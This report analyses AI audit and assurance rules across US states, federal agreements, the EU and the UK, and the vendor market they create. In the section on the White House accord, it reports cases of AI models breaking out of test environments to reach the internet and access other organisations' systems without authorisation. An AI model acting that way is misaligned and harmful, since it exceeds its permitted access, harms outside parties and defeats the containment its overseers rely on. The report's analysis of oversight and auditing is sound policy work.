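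Illinois does not license these auditors, and no state body has to approve the developer's choice. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

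The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention access to the trained model, so an auditor who wanted to run tests would have to argue that access is necessary to judge compliance. By contrast, a notified body under the EU's high-risk rules has an express right to examine a trained model when other means have failed.

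Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe in general terms what it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that copy too.

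The bill the state senate passed, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have an audit done counts as a violation. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most about 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest developers the share would be far smaller. The prospect of publishing a critical report may therefore influence them more than the fine.

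### California

None of California's three relevant laws requires a frontier developer to have an audit. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report on each new model before or when they release it. These reports include the results of catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025), and a developer that used no outside evaluators can report that.

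An earlier version of the bill would have required developers, starting in 2030, to undergo annual third-party audits of their compliance with their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*. The committee chose that date to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not include this requirement.

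On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two more bills, both dealing with auditors. The first, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an official designation, "independent verification organization", for assessors with proven expertise in AI risk, but sets no technical standard for verifying a model. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for designation, with advice from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

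The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, can explain its methods and assess an AI system's risks, manages conflicts of interest, and reaches conclusions free of the client's control. Companies, academic institutions and non-profits can all apply. A designated organisation must report each year on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance, but it does not have to publish its findings about particular models.

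The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary, and the law states that no developer has to hire a designated organisation. Earlier drafts gave developers a stronger reason to hire one. One version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Developers therefore have less to gain from paying for an audit, so the law will probably create less demand than the original design would have.

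The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors of all kinds of AI. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the enacted wording. By January 2029 the same agency must set up a public register, and from then on nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A bank could still hire an unregistered auditor to assess a chatbot's accuracy, as long as the work does not concern legal compliance.

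An auditor on California's register must supply its contact details, certifications, a description of its services, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. It must assign people with the right skills to each audit, but the law does not require the agency to examine them first. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and adopt further professional standards. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes California's two laws as creating a licensing process, which is too strong a description of the register.

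AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence than the Illinois law:

- Auditors may not evaluate systems, controls or assessments that they materially helped to design, develop, implement or operate for the client.
- A person who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee must wait 12 months before working on it.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned such jobs for a year afterwards.

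Licensed accountants satisfy these rules, and the rules on what reports must contain, if they follow their profession's standards and cover the subjects the law requires. This gives accountancy firms an advantage because they already have the necessary procedures, while most specialist AI assessors would have to develop them.

The auditor's report must describe any deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate, and state what the auditor could not assess for lack of evidence or access. It goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and supporting evidence for at least ten years.

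### New York and Virginia

New York's legislators also considered making large developers hire third-party auditors. The requirement was in the original bill, but an amendment removed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes a detailed description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it sets no qualifications for those third parties.

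Regulators in New York could still ask for more information. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the law gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. MultiState adds that the department may consider further reporting or publication requirements. The department could perhaps use such requirements to make developers disclose more about their outside evaluators. Developers in New York would then have to disclose more than those in California, though the two states' laws are otherwise similar. But a power over reporting is a weak basis for compulsory audits.

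Virginia's HB 797, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should create a framework for independent verification organisations, and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission must consider what risks AI poses, whether anyone can measure them and what other states do. It must consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. Virginia may eventually regulate assessors, but HB 797 imposes no duties on developers or auditors, so it does not yet require any service that a firm could sell.

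### Federal testing and the White House accord

Federal testing of frontier models has relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

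CAISI's own staff test the models, so these agreements do not create work for commercial auditors the way the Illinois law does. The tests can show that a model helps a novice attack a computer network, but not whether the developer followed its published framework. CAISI has published some results, including those of a joint test with its British counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024.

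On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, which resemble the way banks separate the staff who manage a risk from the staff who check their work.

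A problem that several of the signatories have had illustrates each layer. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. To prevent this, a developer might block a model's internet access during tests and monitor what it does.

1. The block and the monitoring belong to the first layer, internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
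2. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer could create business for outside assessors, but Mascellino's account mentions no minimum qualifications, schedule, level of access or duty to publish, and doesn't specify how independent the assessor must be. An "auditor or evaluator" could review documents or try to break out of the test environment, and the two would cost different amounts and find different problems. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may end up writing the criteria for their own audits.

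The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, but until then no regulator can use the accord to fine a company that skips its audit.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which the postponement of its high-risk rules did not delay. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and sets no minimum revenue for the developer. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can use its own staff or outsiders for the evaluation.

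The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

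Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to test these models internally and to have independent external evaluators test them too. The evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience of testing models, protect information properly and agree to keep commercial secrets. An outside evaluation is required unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or the developer searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

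The developer describes the evaluations in a report to the EU's AI Office. It publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may learn less about an evaluation under the code than about an audit in Illinois. After release, signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models. This could help academic groups that cannot pay for access, but the requirement does not include a fee for evaluators.

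Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can access the model through the developer's programming interface or by other means, including source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Assessors appointed by the Commission do not depend on the developer's goodwill for their next contract, which is an important advantage over assessors the developer hires.

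The escapes from test environments may give an early indication of how far these powers extend. The Commission could demand documents on how the companies contain and test their models. However, the Act exempts research and testing that developers do before they put a model on the market. If that exemption covers these tests, the Commission's powers could be much weaker over accidents during development than over models on the market.

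### One developer under all these rules

A hypothetical California company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to release a model in March 2029, in all three states and the EU. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has signed the EU code and made the same commitments as the accord's signatories, and Congress has not overridden the state laws. The table shows to what extent four pieces of outside work would meet these rules and commitments.

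| Outside work | Illinois | California and New York | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Evidence for the audit | Optional; the developer discloses it | Required, with exceptions | Not enough alone, as it does not test controls |
| Testing whether safeguards hold | Evidence for the audit | Optional; the developer discloses it | Part of the evaluation | Fits the third layer |
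| Checking compliance with the framework | Required | Optional | Does not replace model tests | Helps with the third layer |
| Assessing internal controls | Required | Optional | Does not replace model tests | Fits the third layer |

The tests are the easiest work to reuse. In January an outside laboratory asks the model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, then tries to get past its safeguards. The company includes the results in its report to the AI Office and summarises them in the disclosures the states require. Later in the year, the Illinois auditor reads the laboratory's report to check that the company carried out the tests it promised in its framework. The company pays for the tests once but must still pay for the audit.

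The Illinois auditor's review of internal controls could also serve as the external check under the accord. Because the state laws are so similar, the auditor could check the company's compliance with SB 53 at the same time. That would make the work a covered AI audit in California, so the auditor would have to register there and follow the state's independence rules. If the auditor had designed the company's testing programme, it could not audit that programme, and the company would need a second firm.

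Confidentiality could prevent other reuse. If the company lets the Illinois auditor read sensitive files only on its premises, the auditor cannot pass copies to a European evaluator. The Commission can still run its own tests after a favourable report from either of them. The company has more reason to prepare for the Commission's questions because the maximum fine it would face from the Commission is about $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

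A smaller model from the same company, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, would need an external evaluation under the EU code but would fall below the threshold for frontier models in all three states. If a vendor built hiring software on either model, none of this work would count towards New York City's bias audit, because nobody would have measured how often the software selects people of each sex and race.

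## How does a patchwork of rules change what is worth building and buying?

Each new national or state rule gives AI assurance vendors another duty to help customers meet. But uncertainty about the rules makes customers put off buying, and differences between the rules can leave each group of customers too small to justify its own product. Companies may follow the strictest rule everywhere, because that can cost less than keeping a separate version for each market. Economic reasoning shows when each outcome is likely, but there is little evidence on which prevails in AI assurance. The most useful evidence comes from the UK.

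### More rules, more to sell

New York City's bias audit law directly creates demand for outside assessors. Most other rules create work that a business can do itself, and vendors sell software that makes the work cheaper. This software becomes more worthwhile with each regime a company sells into, even if no single rule is strict. As an invented example, suppose compliance work costs a company $50,000 a year per regime, and software priced at $60,000 a year would cut that cost by 20%. The software would save $30,000 a year across three regimes, which is less than its price, but $80,000 across eight, which makes it worth buying.

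The 20% saving is a projection from *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms*, a February 2026 press release from the research and advisory company Gartner. Gartner expected spending on AI governance to reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030, growth of about 19% a year. It linked this growth to fragmented AI regulation, which it predicted would quadruple and reach 75% of the world's economies by 2030.

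This forecast is weak evidence of demand for third-party assurance. Gartner published no method with it, and described the $1 billion both as spending on AI governance and as "total compliance spend", which would normally include lawyers and staff. The software it discusses helps a company keep track of its own AI systems, so a sale doesn't mean anyone independent has examined them. Gartner also sells advice to the companies that make and buy such software. It reported, from a survey of 360 organisations, that those using these platforms were 3.4 times more likely to govern AI highly effectively, but companies that already take governance seriously are probably more likely to buy a platform.

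If Gartner's forecast is right, regulation will quadruple while spending roughly doubles, which suggests that each new rule adds less spending than the last. This could happen if later regimes are smaller or if companies reuse work they did for earlier ones. The comparison is rough because Gartner gave no starting year for the quadrupling.

Other estimates differ enormously because they count different things. The Social Market Foundation forecasts $276 billion by 2030, about 276 times Gartner's figure for that year, and its forecast covers technologies for alignment, security, auditing, authentication and risk management. DSIT's estimate of £1.01 billion in value added for the UK alone in 2024 exceeds Gartner's figure for worldwide spending in 2026.

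A new rule may also create very few sales. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found only around 20 employers in New York City that had completed and published an audit under the bias law. After interviewing 17 practitioners and experts, it concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing market that made hiring fairer. Counting regimes gives this law the same weight as one that few companies can avoid.

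### Why buyers wait

Uncertainty can stop a company from buying assurance even when the purchase looks profitable. In an invented example, assurance costs 100 and will be worth 150 to the company if a proposed rule takes effect, but only 20 if it does not. The company thinks the rule has a 70% chance of taking effect.

- If the company buys now, the assurance is worth 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 20 = 111 on average, so the company gains 11.
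- If it waits to find out, it buys only if the rule takes effect, and then gains 50. The average gain is 0.7 × 50 = 35, or 30 after subtracting a cost of 5 for the delay.

The company should therefore wait, even though the rule will probably take effect and buying now would be better than never buying. In general, waiting is worth (1 − *p*) × (*C* − *L*) − *w* more than buying now, where *p* is the chance that the rule takes effect, *C* is the price of assurance, *L* is its value without the rule, and *w* is the cost of waiting. In this example, the difference is 0.3 × 80 − 5 = 19.

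If the rule took effect, the company would buy assurance whether or not it had waited, so the 150 that assurance would then be worth is not in the formula. A heavier fine would therefore not make this company buy sooner, as long as it could still comply in time. It would buy at once only if it were at least 94% sure that the rule would take effect, or if waiting cost more than 24.

Waiting until a rule is certain could become expensive if many companies do it. Assessors who get few orders have little reason to train staff, and once the rule is settled, their customers all arrive together. A company at the back of the queue might have to keep its product off the market for months. The EU's medical device assessors feared a similar rush. Each company can still be right to wait, given the information it has, since buying early would not shorten the queue by much.

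Vendors can reduce the problem by separately selling whatever is useful without the rule. Suppose 15 of the 100 pays for a list of the company's AI systems, which is worth 20 whether or not the rule passes. The company gains 5 from the list either way, so it has no reason to wait. It delays only the remaining 85, which pays for work that is worthless without the rule. Uncertainty therefore favours products that do not depend on any one law.

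Some evidence suggests that companies behave like this. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* found that demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations and does not reflect the value of independent assurance. Wahl (2026) summarised it in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, writing that uneven regulation has left many organisations in "wait-and-see mode". Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if more companies had their systems assessed. The summary also lists causes unrelated to fragmentation, including ignorance of the risks, fear of exposing trade secrets, and confidence in internal testing teams.

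Many people in the field favour legislation as a remedy. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports on a workshop that Partnership on AI held in Glasgow in 2026, where 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. Asked which actions were most promising, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation, and 41% chose registers of AI uses and incident reporting. The attendees were experts, policymakers and practitioners in AI assurance, and some of them would gain from a legal requirement to buy it. The poll did not cover the companies that are holding back from buying assurance.

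A new law can end companies' wait to buy assurance only if they believe it will take effect on time. Colorado replaced its first AI law before it took effect, so any company that bought impact assessments early paid for work the new law does not require. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems only weeks before the first deadline. After these changes, careful buyers will treat even an enacted law as uncertain.

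Sellers and investors face the same choice. In early 2025, an interviewee told ICAEW that more assurers were probably trying to work out what to do about AI tools than were doing it. Panellists in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* said that venture capitalists were hesitant to invest in this market and that industry demand was not yet strong enough, though they blamed this largely on a lack of visibility. Fathom promotes a system of independent verification organisations, so it has an interest in arguing that the market needs help.

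### When a market is too small to serve

Even when every rule is certain, differences between rules can make some products unprofitable. Suppose a software vendor is considering three add-on modules, each producing the evidence one regime requires. Each module costs $2 million to build and maintain, a figure that is also invented.

| | Regime A | Regime B | Regime C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module's earnings | 5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
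| Module's cost | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Profit or loss | 3 | −0.5 | −1.2 |

The vendor builds only the module for regime A. Customers in B and C would pay 2.3 in total, but they need different evidence, and neither group would pay enough to cover the cost of its own module. If B and C required the same evidence, the vendor could sell one module to both groups for 2.3 and make a profit of 0.3. The two governments could make this possible without weakening their rules, either by writing the same requirement or by agreeing to accept the same evidence.

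The vendor may also sell a shared core of features that customers need under all three regimes, such as an inventory of AI systems and a record of tests. Suppose the core costs 3 and earns 4. The vendor can profitably sell it everywhere, but customers in B and C get nothing else. If regime A then postpones its rule and expected earnings from the module for A fall from 5 to 1.8, the vendor drops that module too and sells only the core. The product then checks only what the three laws have in common and leaves out a serious risk that only one of them covers.

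Customers in B and C can still do the missing work by hand or hire a local firm. A specialist who already knows regime B might build the B module for 1 and make a profit of 0.5, while the larger vendor would lose money on it. If cheaper software development cut the cost to 0.7 per module, the larger vendor would build all three. Some costs are harder to reduce, such as those of tracking changes in the law and answering for mistakes. The model therefore applies best to small regimes with unusual requirements that need expensive expert work.

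Demand can also split within a single country. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* describes a "fragmentation tax" that arises because organisations that need to rely on assurance work do not share it or recognise each other's. If a vendor's customers each require a different evaluation, the vendor has to pay for several, even if all the customers follow the same law.

How much the core could cover is still uncertain. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) combines ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk management framework into one scheme, so that a company can collect evidence once and reuse it. It leaves to future research how much duplicated work this would save. It also cautions that neither an ISO certificate nor alignment with NIST's framework amounts to conformity with the AI Act. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), whether the EU's harmonised standards and the NIST framework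 will converge on the same requirements is an open empirical question. If they do, a vendor could move more features from the modules into the core.

### When companies follow the strictest rule everywhere

The vendor in the module example adds features only where they are profitable. Companies sometimes do the opposite, applying one regime's strict rule to everything they sell. David Vogel, a retired professor at the University of California, Berkeley, named this the California effect. In a radio report by Ma and Woods (2022), Vogel gave the state's limits on car emissions as the prime example and also mentioned energy-saving appliances, warning labels and building codes.

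One state's rule can change what a company sells in other states, because keeping two versions of a product adds costs. Suppose a carmaker has already designed a cleaner car for California. Using invented figures, selling it in the other states too would add 3 to the carmaker's costs, while continuing to make a dirtier model for them would add 4. The carmaker would sell the cleaner car everywhere, although only California requires it. If the cleaner parts were more expensive and the first figure rose to 5, the carmaker would keep both models.

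Studies of car emission standards support the idea. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013) analysed 129 countries over 20 years and concluded that the standards spread because countries wanted to stay competitive in international markets. Neumayer and Perkins found that developing countries that exported cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves.

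California's influence looks weaker when environmental policy is measured more broadly. *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) compared the costs of reducing pollution in each American state between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had at best a minor effect on other states. One possible explanation is that a rule is more likely to spread when it changes the design of a product that companies sell in many places. A carmaker can sell the same clean car in any state, while a filter on a factory chimney serves only the state where the factory stands.

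Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, extended the theory to the EU and called the result the Brussels effect. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford set out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet before its rules spread through markets alone:

- It has a consumer market so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
- It has the institutions to turn that market power into rules that companies must obey.
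- It has the political will to make the rules strict, since a company that already meets a stricter rule elsewhere has nothing to change.
- It regulates "inelastic" targets, which cannot easily move away. Investors can take their money to another country to avoid a rule, but consumers stay where they are.
- Companies find it impossible or unprofitable to follow different rules in different markets. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

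Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. Two global companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another, so the strictest competition authority can decide the outcome everywhere. A company may be unable to separate its European users' data from everyone else's. Another could make two versions of its product but would lose the savings from producing one at a larger scale. Some companies also choose a single standard to protect their reputation, since customers elsewhere might learn that Europeans get better treatment.

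Bradford calls this change in companies' behaviour the de facto effect and distinguishes it from the de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already bears the cost of EU rules has a reason to lobby for similar laws at home, so that its domestic competitors bear it too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company's investment in compliance then makes it harder for new competitors to enter the market. An established assurance vendor could benefit in the same way if it paid early to learn the EU's rules.

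### Would the EU's AI rules spread?

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of Bradford's theory to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread both through companies' choices and through other countries' laws. Their five factors are close to Bradford's, but they put more weight on the cost of offering two versions of an AI system. That cost is high if compliance requires "early forking", where a company changes something fundamental early in development and then has to maintain two systems. It is low for a notice telling users they are talking to a chatbot, which a company can easily show only in Europe.

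They expected requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread more readily than others. Their expectations also varied by product. The table lists these expectations alongside the Act's current procedures.

| Type of AI | Would companies comply outside the EU? Siegmann and Anderljung's view | Who checks it under the Act |
|---|---|---|
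| Medical devices and some other regulated products | Likely, where the requirements are new | Often a notified body |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible, if buyers see compliance as a sign of quality and the industry is international | The provider |
| Remote biometric identification | Perhaps, if the EU's rules become the gold standard | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies the standards |
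| Credit scoring and education | Unlikely, because these markets are mostly regional | The provider |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some, if compliance affects how developers train them | The developer, plus outside evaluators under the voluntary code |

Even a strong Brussels effect might create little work for outside assessors. If a vendor of hiring software applied the EU's rules worldwide, its customers in Singapore would get a better documented product, but the vendor's own staff would still assess it. Vendors can also confine a conformity assessment to one market more easily than they can a model's design. They can train a single model to meet the EU's requirements, sell it everywhere and prepare the formal evidence only for Europe.

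Privacy law is the closest precedent, and it spread unevenly. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users two of the rights in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, to have their data erased and to move it elsewhere. They also point out that it is hard to tell whether a government with a similar law copied the EU or was responding to the same problem, so counting such laws does not reliably measure the EU's influence.

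The strictest regime is also hard to identify when regimes require different things. New York City requires data on race that a provider in Germany may be unable to collect, while the EU requires documentation and human oversight that New York's audit does not cover. A hiring vendor that complies with one set of rules must still do more to comply with the other. Following the strictest regime everywhere works only if that regime includes most of what the others require.

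Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that the effect is weaker for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. Many governments want their own language models and control over their own data, and some in European industry and government think the AI Act overburdens small companies. The chapter does not measure what companies do, but the EU postponed its high-risk rules the following year, and Bradford had predicted in 2014 that any limits to the EU's regulatory power would probably come from within the EU. The missing standards are also a problem, because a company cannot adopt requirements worldwide until it knows them in detail. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* described observers as speculating about the AI Act's influence while much of its implementation was unfinished. Implementation for high-risk systems will remain unfinished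 until at least December 2027.

### Evidence from the UK

The UK is a useful place to compare these theories because it has no general AI law, but many of its companies trade with places that do. If companies follow the strictest rule everywhere, British buyers would probably want assurance that their products comply with EU law, even those sold only in the UK. If separate rules split the market, vendors would probably serve the largest regimes first and offer British customers a general assurance product.

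The clearest evidence comes from *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), for which the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, interviewed assurance providers. The providers said that reputation was still the main reason clients came to them, but that foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act and New York's bias law were becoming more important. They were giving priority to assurance against international regulations, and needed to do more work before they could offer it for British regimes such as the Online Safety Act and the new rules for digital markets.

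Both theories can explain why providers put the EU first. Their lack of readiness for British law fits the module model better, since they had focused on a larger foreign market and left a smaller one at home for later. They also tended to use the AI Act and NIST's framework to inform a service that they adapted to each client, which resembles a shared core more than strict compliance with EU law. However, the regulators did not interview buyers. A British company that asks about the AI Act may be selling in Europe, where the Act applies to it directly, and the study does not separate such companies from those that sell only in the UK.

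In DSIT's survey of business leaders, 43% of firms felt they had a limited understanding of both the UK's approach to regulation and those of other countries. When asked what made the terminology of AI assurance hard to understand or use, 31% cited a lack of international standardisation, and 25% cited a lack of standardisation within the UK. Aligning terms across borders would therefore solve only part of the problem, because terms also differ between British industries. People who work on self-driving vehicles spoke of "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI, those in recruitment preferred "ethical" AI, and those in finance were more comfortable with "risk management" than with "assurance".

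The same survey suggests that foreign law had so far had little influence on what British businesses know. Almost all respondents were familiar with risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), which are useful under nearly any regime. Only 62% were familiar with bias audits, which New York City requires, and 61% with conformity assessments, which the EU requires. Businesses may know about a service without buying it, but the figures are consistent with general services being easier to sell than those designed for one law.

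DSIT also estimated that possible spending on AI assurance in the UK exceeded the market's turnover by £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The range is wide, and the estimate concerns what companies might spend, so vendors cannot count on it as future orders. Waiting and split demand could both contribute to this gap, but so could the other problems DSIT found, including buyers' ignorance of the risks, doubts about the quality of the services, and assessors' lack of access to models. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that several factors limited both supply and demand in that sector too. The sector's main customer is the British government, which sets its own requirements, so foreign rules are unlikely to be the main obstacle there.

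## How do vendors sell one product across many regimes?

Most vendors that sell AI assurance in several regimes build one common product and add a module for each rule. They keep the modules cheap with crosswalks, which are tables that map one rule's requirements onto another's so that customers can reuse evidence. Other vendors specialise in one regime, extend an existing certification business, or sell tests that they have linked to legal requirements. A few certify products against a private standard. The main example is AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents.

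### Governance platforms

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares ten commercial platforms before presenting a cheaper tool. The platforms draw on four common components: a register of the customer's AI systems, a risk assessment, automatic tests of models, and an assessment of compliance with particular rules. Only the compliance assessment has to change much from one regime to the next.

The table gives the rules and prices that Yang and colleagues listed, with monthly prices converted to yearly ones.

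| Platform | Rules supported | Price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Credo AI | EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST framework, New York City bias audit law, a Colorado insurance law | Not public |
| LumeNova | EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST framework, New York City bias audit law, a Colorado insurance regulation | Not public |
| OpenLayer | EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST, OWASP (lists of common software weaknesses) | Not public |
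| OneTrust | EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST framework | $9,900 to $27,300, depending on the policy |
| VerifyWise | EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 | $9,600 for two frameworks and five AI uses |
| Collibra | EU AI Act, NIST framework | $170,000 |
| Vanta | More than 35 frameworks, mostly unnamed | From $14,000 |
| IBM watsonx.governance | None | $36,000 for five AI uses and 25 users |
| Atlan | None | From $100,000 |
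| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | None | $353,500 for one model unit running constantly |

Six of the ten platforms list the EU's AI Act, two list New York City's law, and none lists the rules in Illinois, California or South Korea. This fits the module model from the previous section, in which vendors build for the largest regimes first. However, ten prominent platforms are a small sample, and Vanta's full list may include some of the missing laws. The prices are hard to compare because they cover different things. Amazon's, for instance, is the cost of running a model continuously.

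Credo AI, LumeNova, VerifyWise and Collibra use a separate questionnaire for each rule, so a customer may have to describe the same system several times. OneTrust, OpenLayer and Vanta collect information automatically from the customer's software. That saves typing, but it works only after the customer has built the system, when changing the design is more expensive.

Smaller vendors also sell material for each rule separately. 6clicks' marketplace has separate content for the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* appears alongside a catalogue of policy templates, including one for SB 24-205, the Colorado law that the state replaced before it took effect. A vendor loses little when a template becomes useless, which is one reason to start with templates and build expensive tests later.

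### Specialists, certifiers and testing companies

Some vendors design a service for one law, as New York's bias auditors do and as DEKRA plans to do with its assessments of biometric systems in the EU. Such a specialist can learn exactly what evidence one regulator accepts, but its income depends on one legislature.

Certification bodies and accountancy firms already have clients who pay them to check other things. Schellman sells SOC 2 and other reports on controls, security assessments for card payments and for cloud services used by the US government, and certificates for several ISO standards. It has added ISO/IEC 42001 certification and red teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses) (Schellman, 2026). Other accountancy firms are following. O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reported one firm's accreditation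 in July, and PwC has launched a service called Assurance for AI.

Vendors can reuse a client's work on one standard for another. Sensiba tells companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that they have a head start on AIUC-1, because the two overlap, particularly in governance and data security. A company can pursue both at once and show the same access policy to both sets of assessors, but it would still need new evidence on how its agent behaves.

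Testing companies work in the other direction, starting with tests of a model and linking them to rules. LatticeFlow AI keeps a library that breaks each framework into risks and controls (the measures a company takes to meet a requirement), then links the controls to pass-or-fail tests. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 6 risks and 49 controls but no tests yet. A framework can therefore appear in a vendor's library before it has any tests, so customers have reason to ask whether the vendor can test against it.

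### How a crosswalk works

Suppose the vendor of the bank's hiring software wants to use the same evidence for the AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

1. It splits each rule into single requirements. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, contains several. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, reject a result and stop the system, among other things.
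2. It matches requirements on the same subject. One requirement can match many passages. HITRUST, an American security certification organisation, maps a single draft requirement on AI security to guidance from two US agencies and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The matching passages deal with updates, with validating a system before and during use, and with documentation.
3. It attaches a control to the matched requirements. Here, the control is a button that lets recruiters overrule the software's ranking.
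4. It collects the evidence once, in a log of every ranking that recruiters accept or overrule.
5. It files the log under each of the three frameworks, and the compliance software marks the requirement as met in all of them.

A vendor can map each framework to one central list of controls, since a separate crosswalk for every pair of frameworks soon becomes impractical. AtomicTrust's *EU AI Act enforcement begins August 2, 2026* advertises a platform that covers at least 27 frameworks. Connecting 27 frameworks takes 27 mappings to a central list, compared with 351 pairwise crosswalks (27 × 26 ÷ 2). Adding another framework takes one more mapping instead of 27 more crosswalks. But an error in the central list affects every framework mapped to it.

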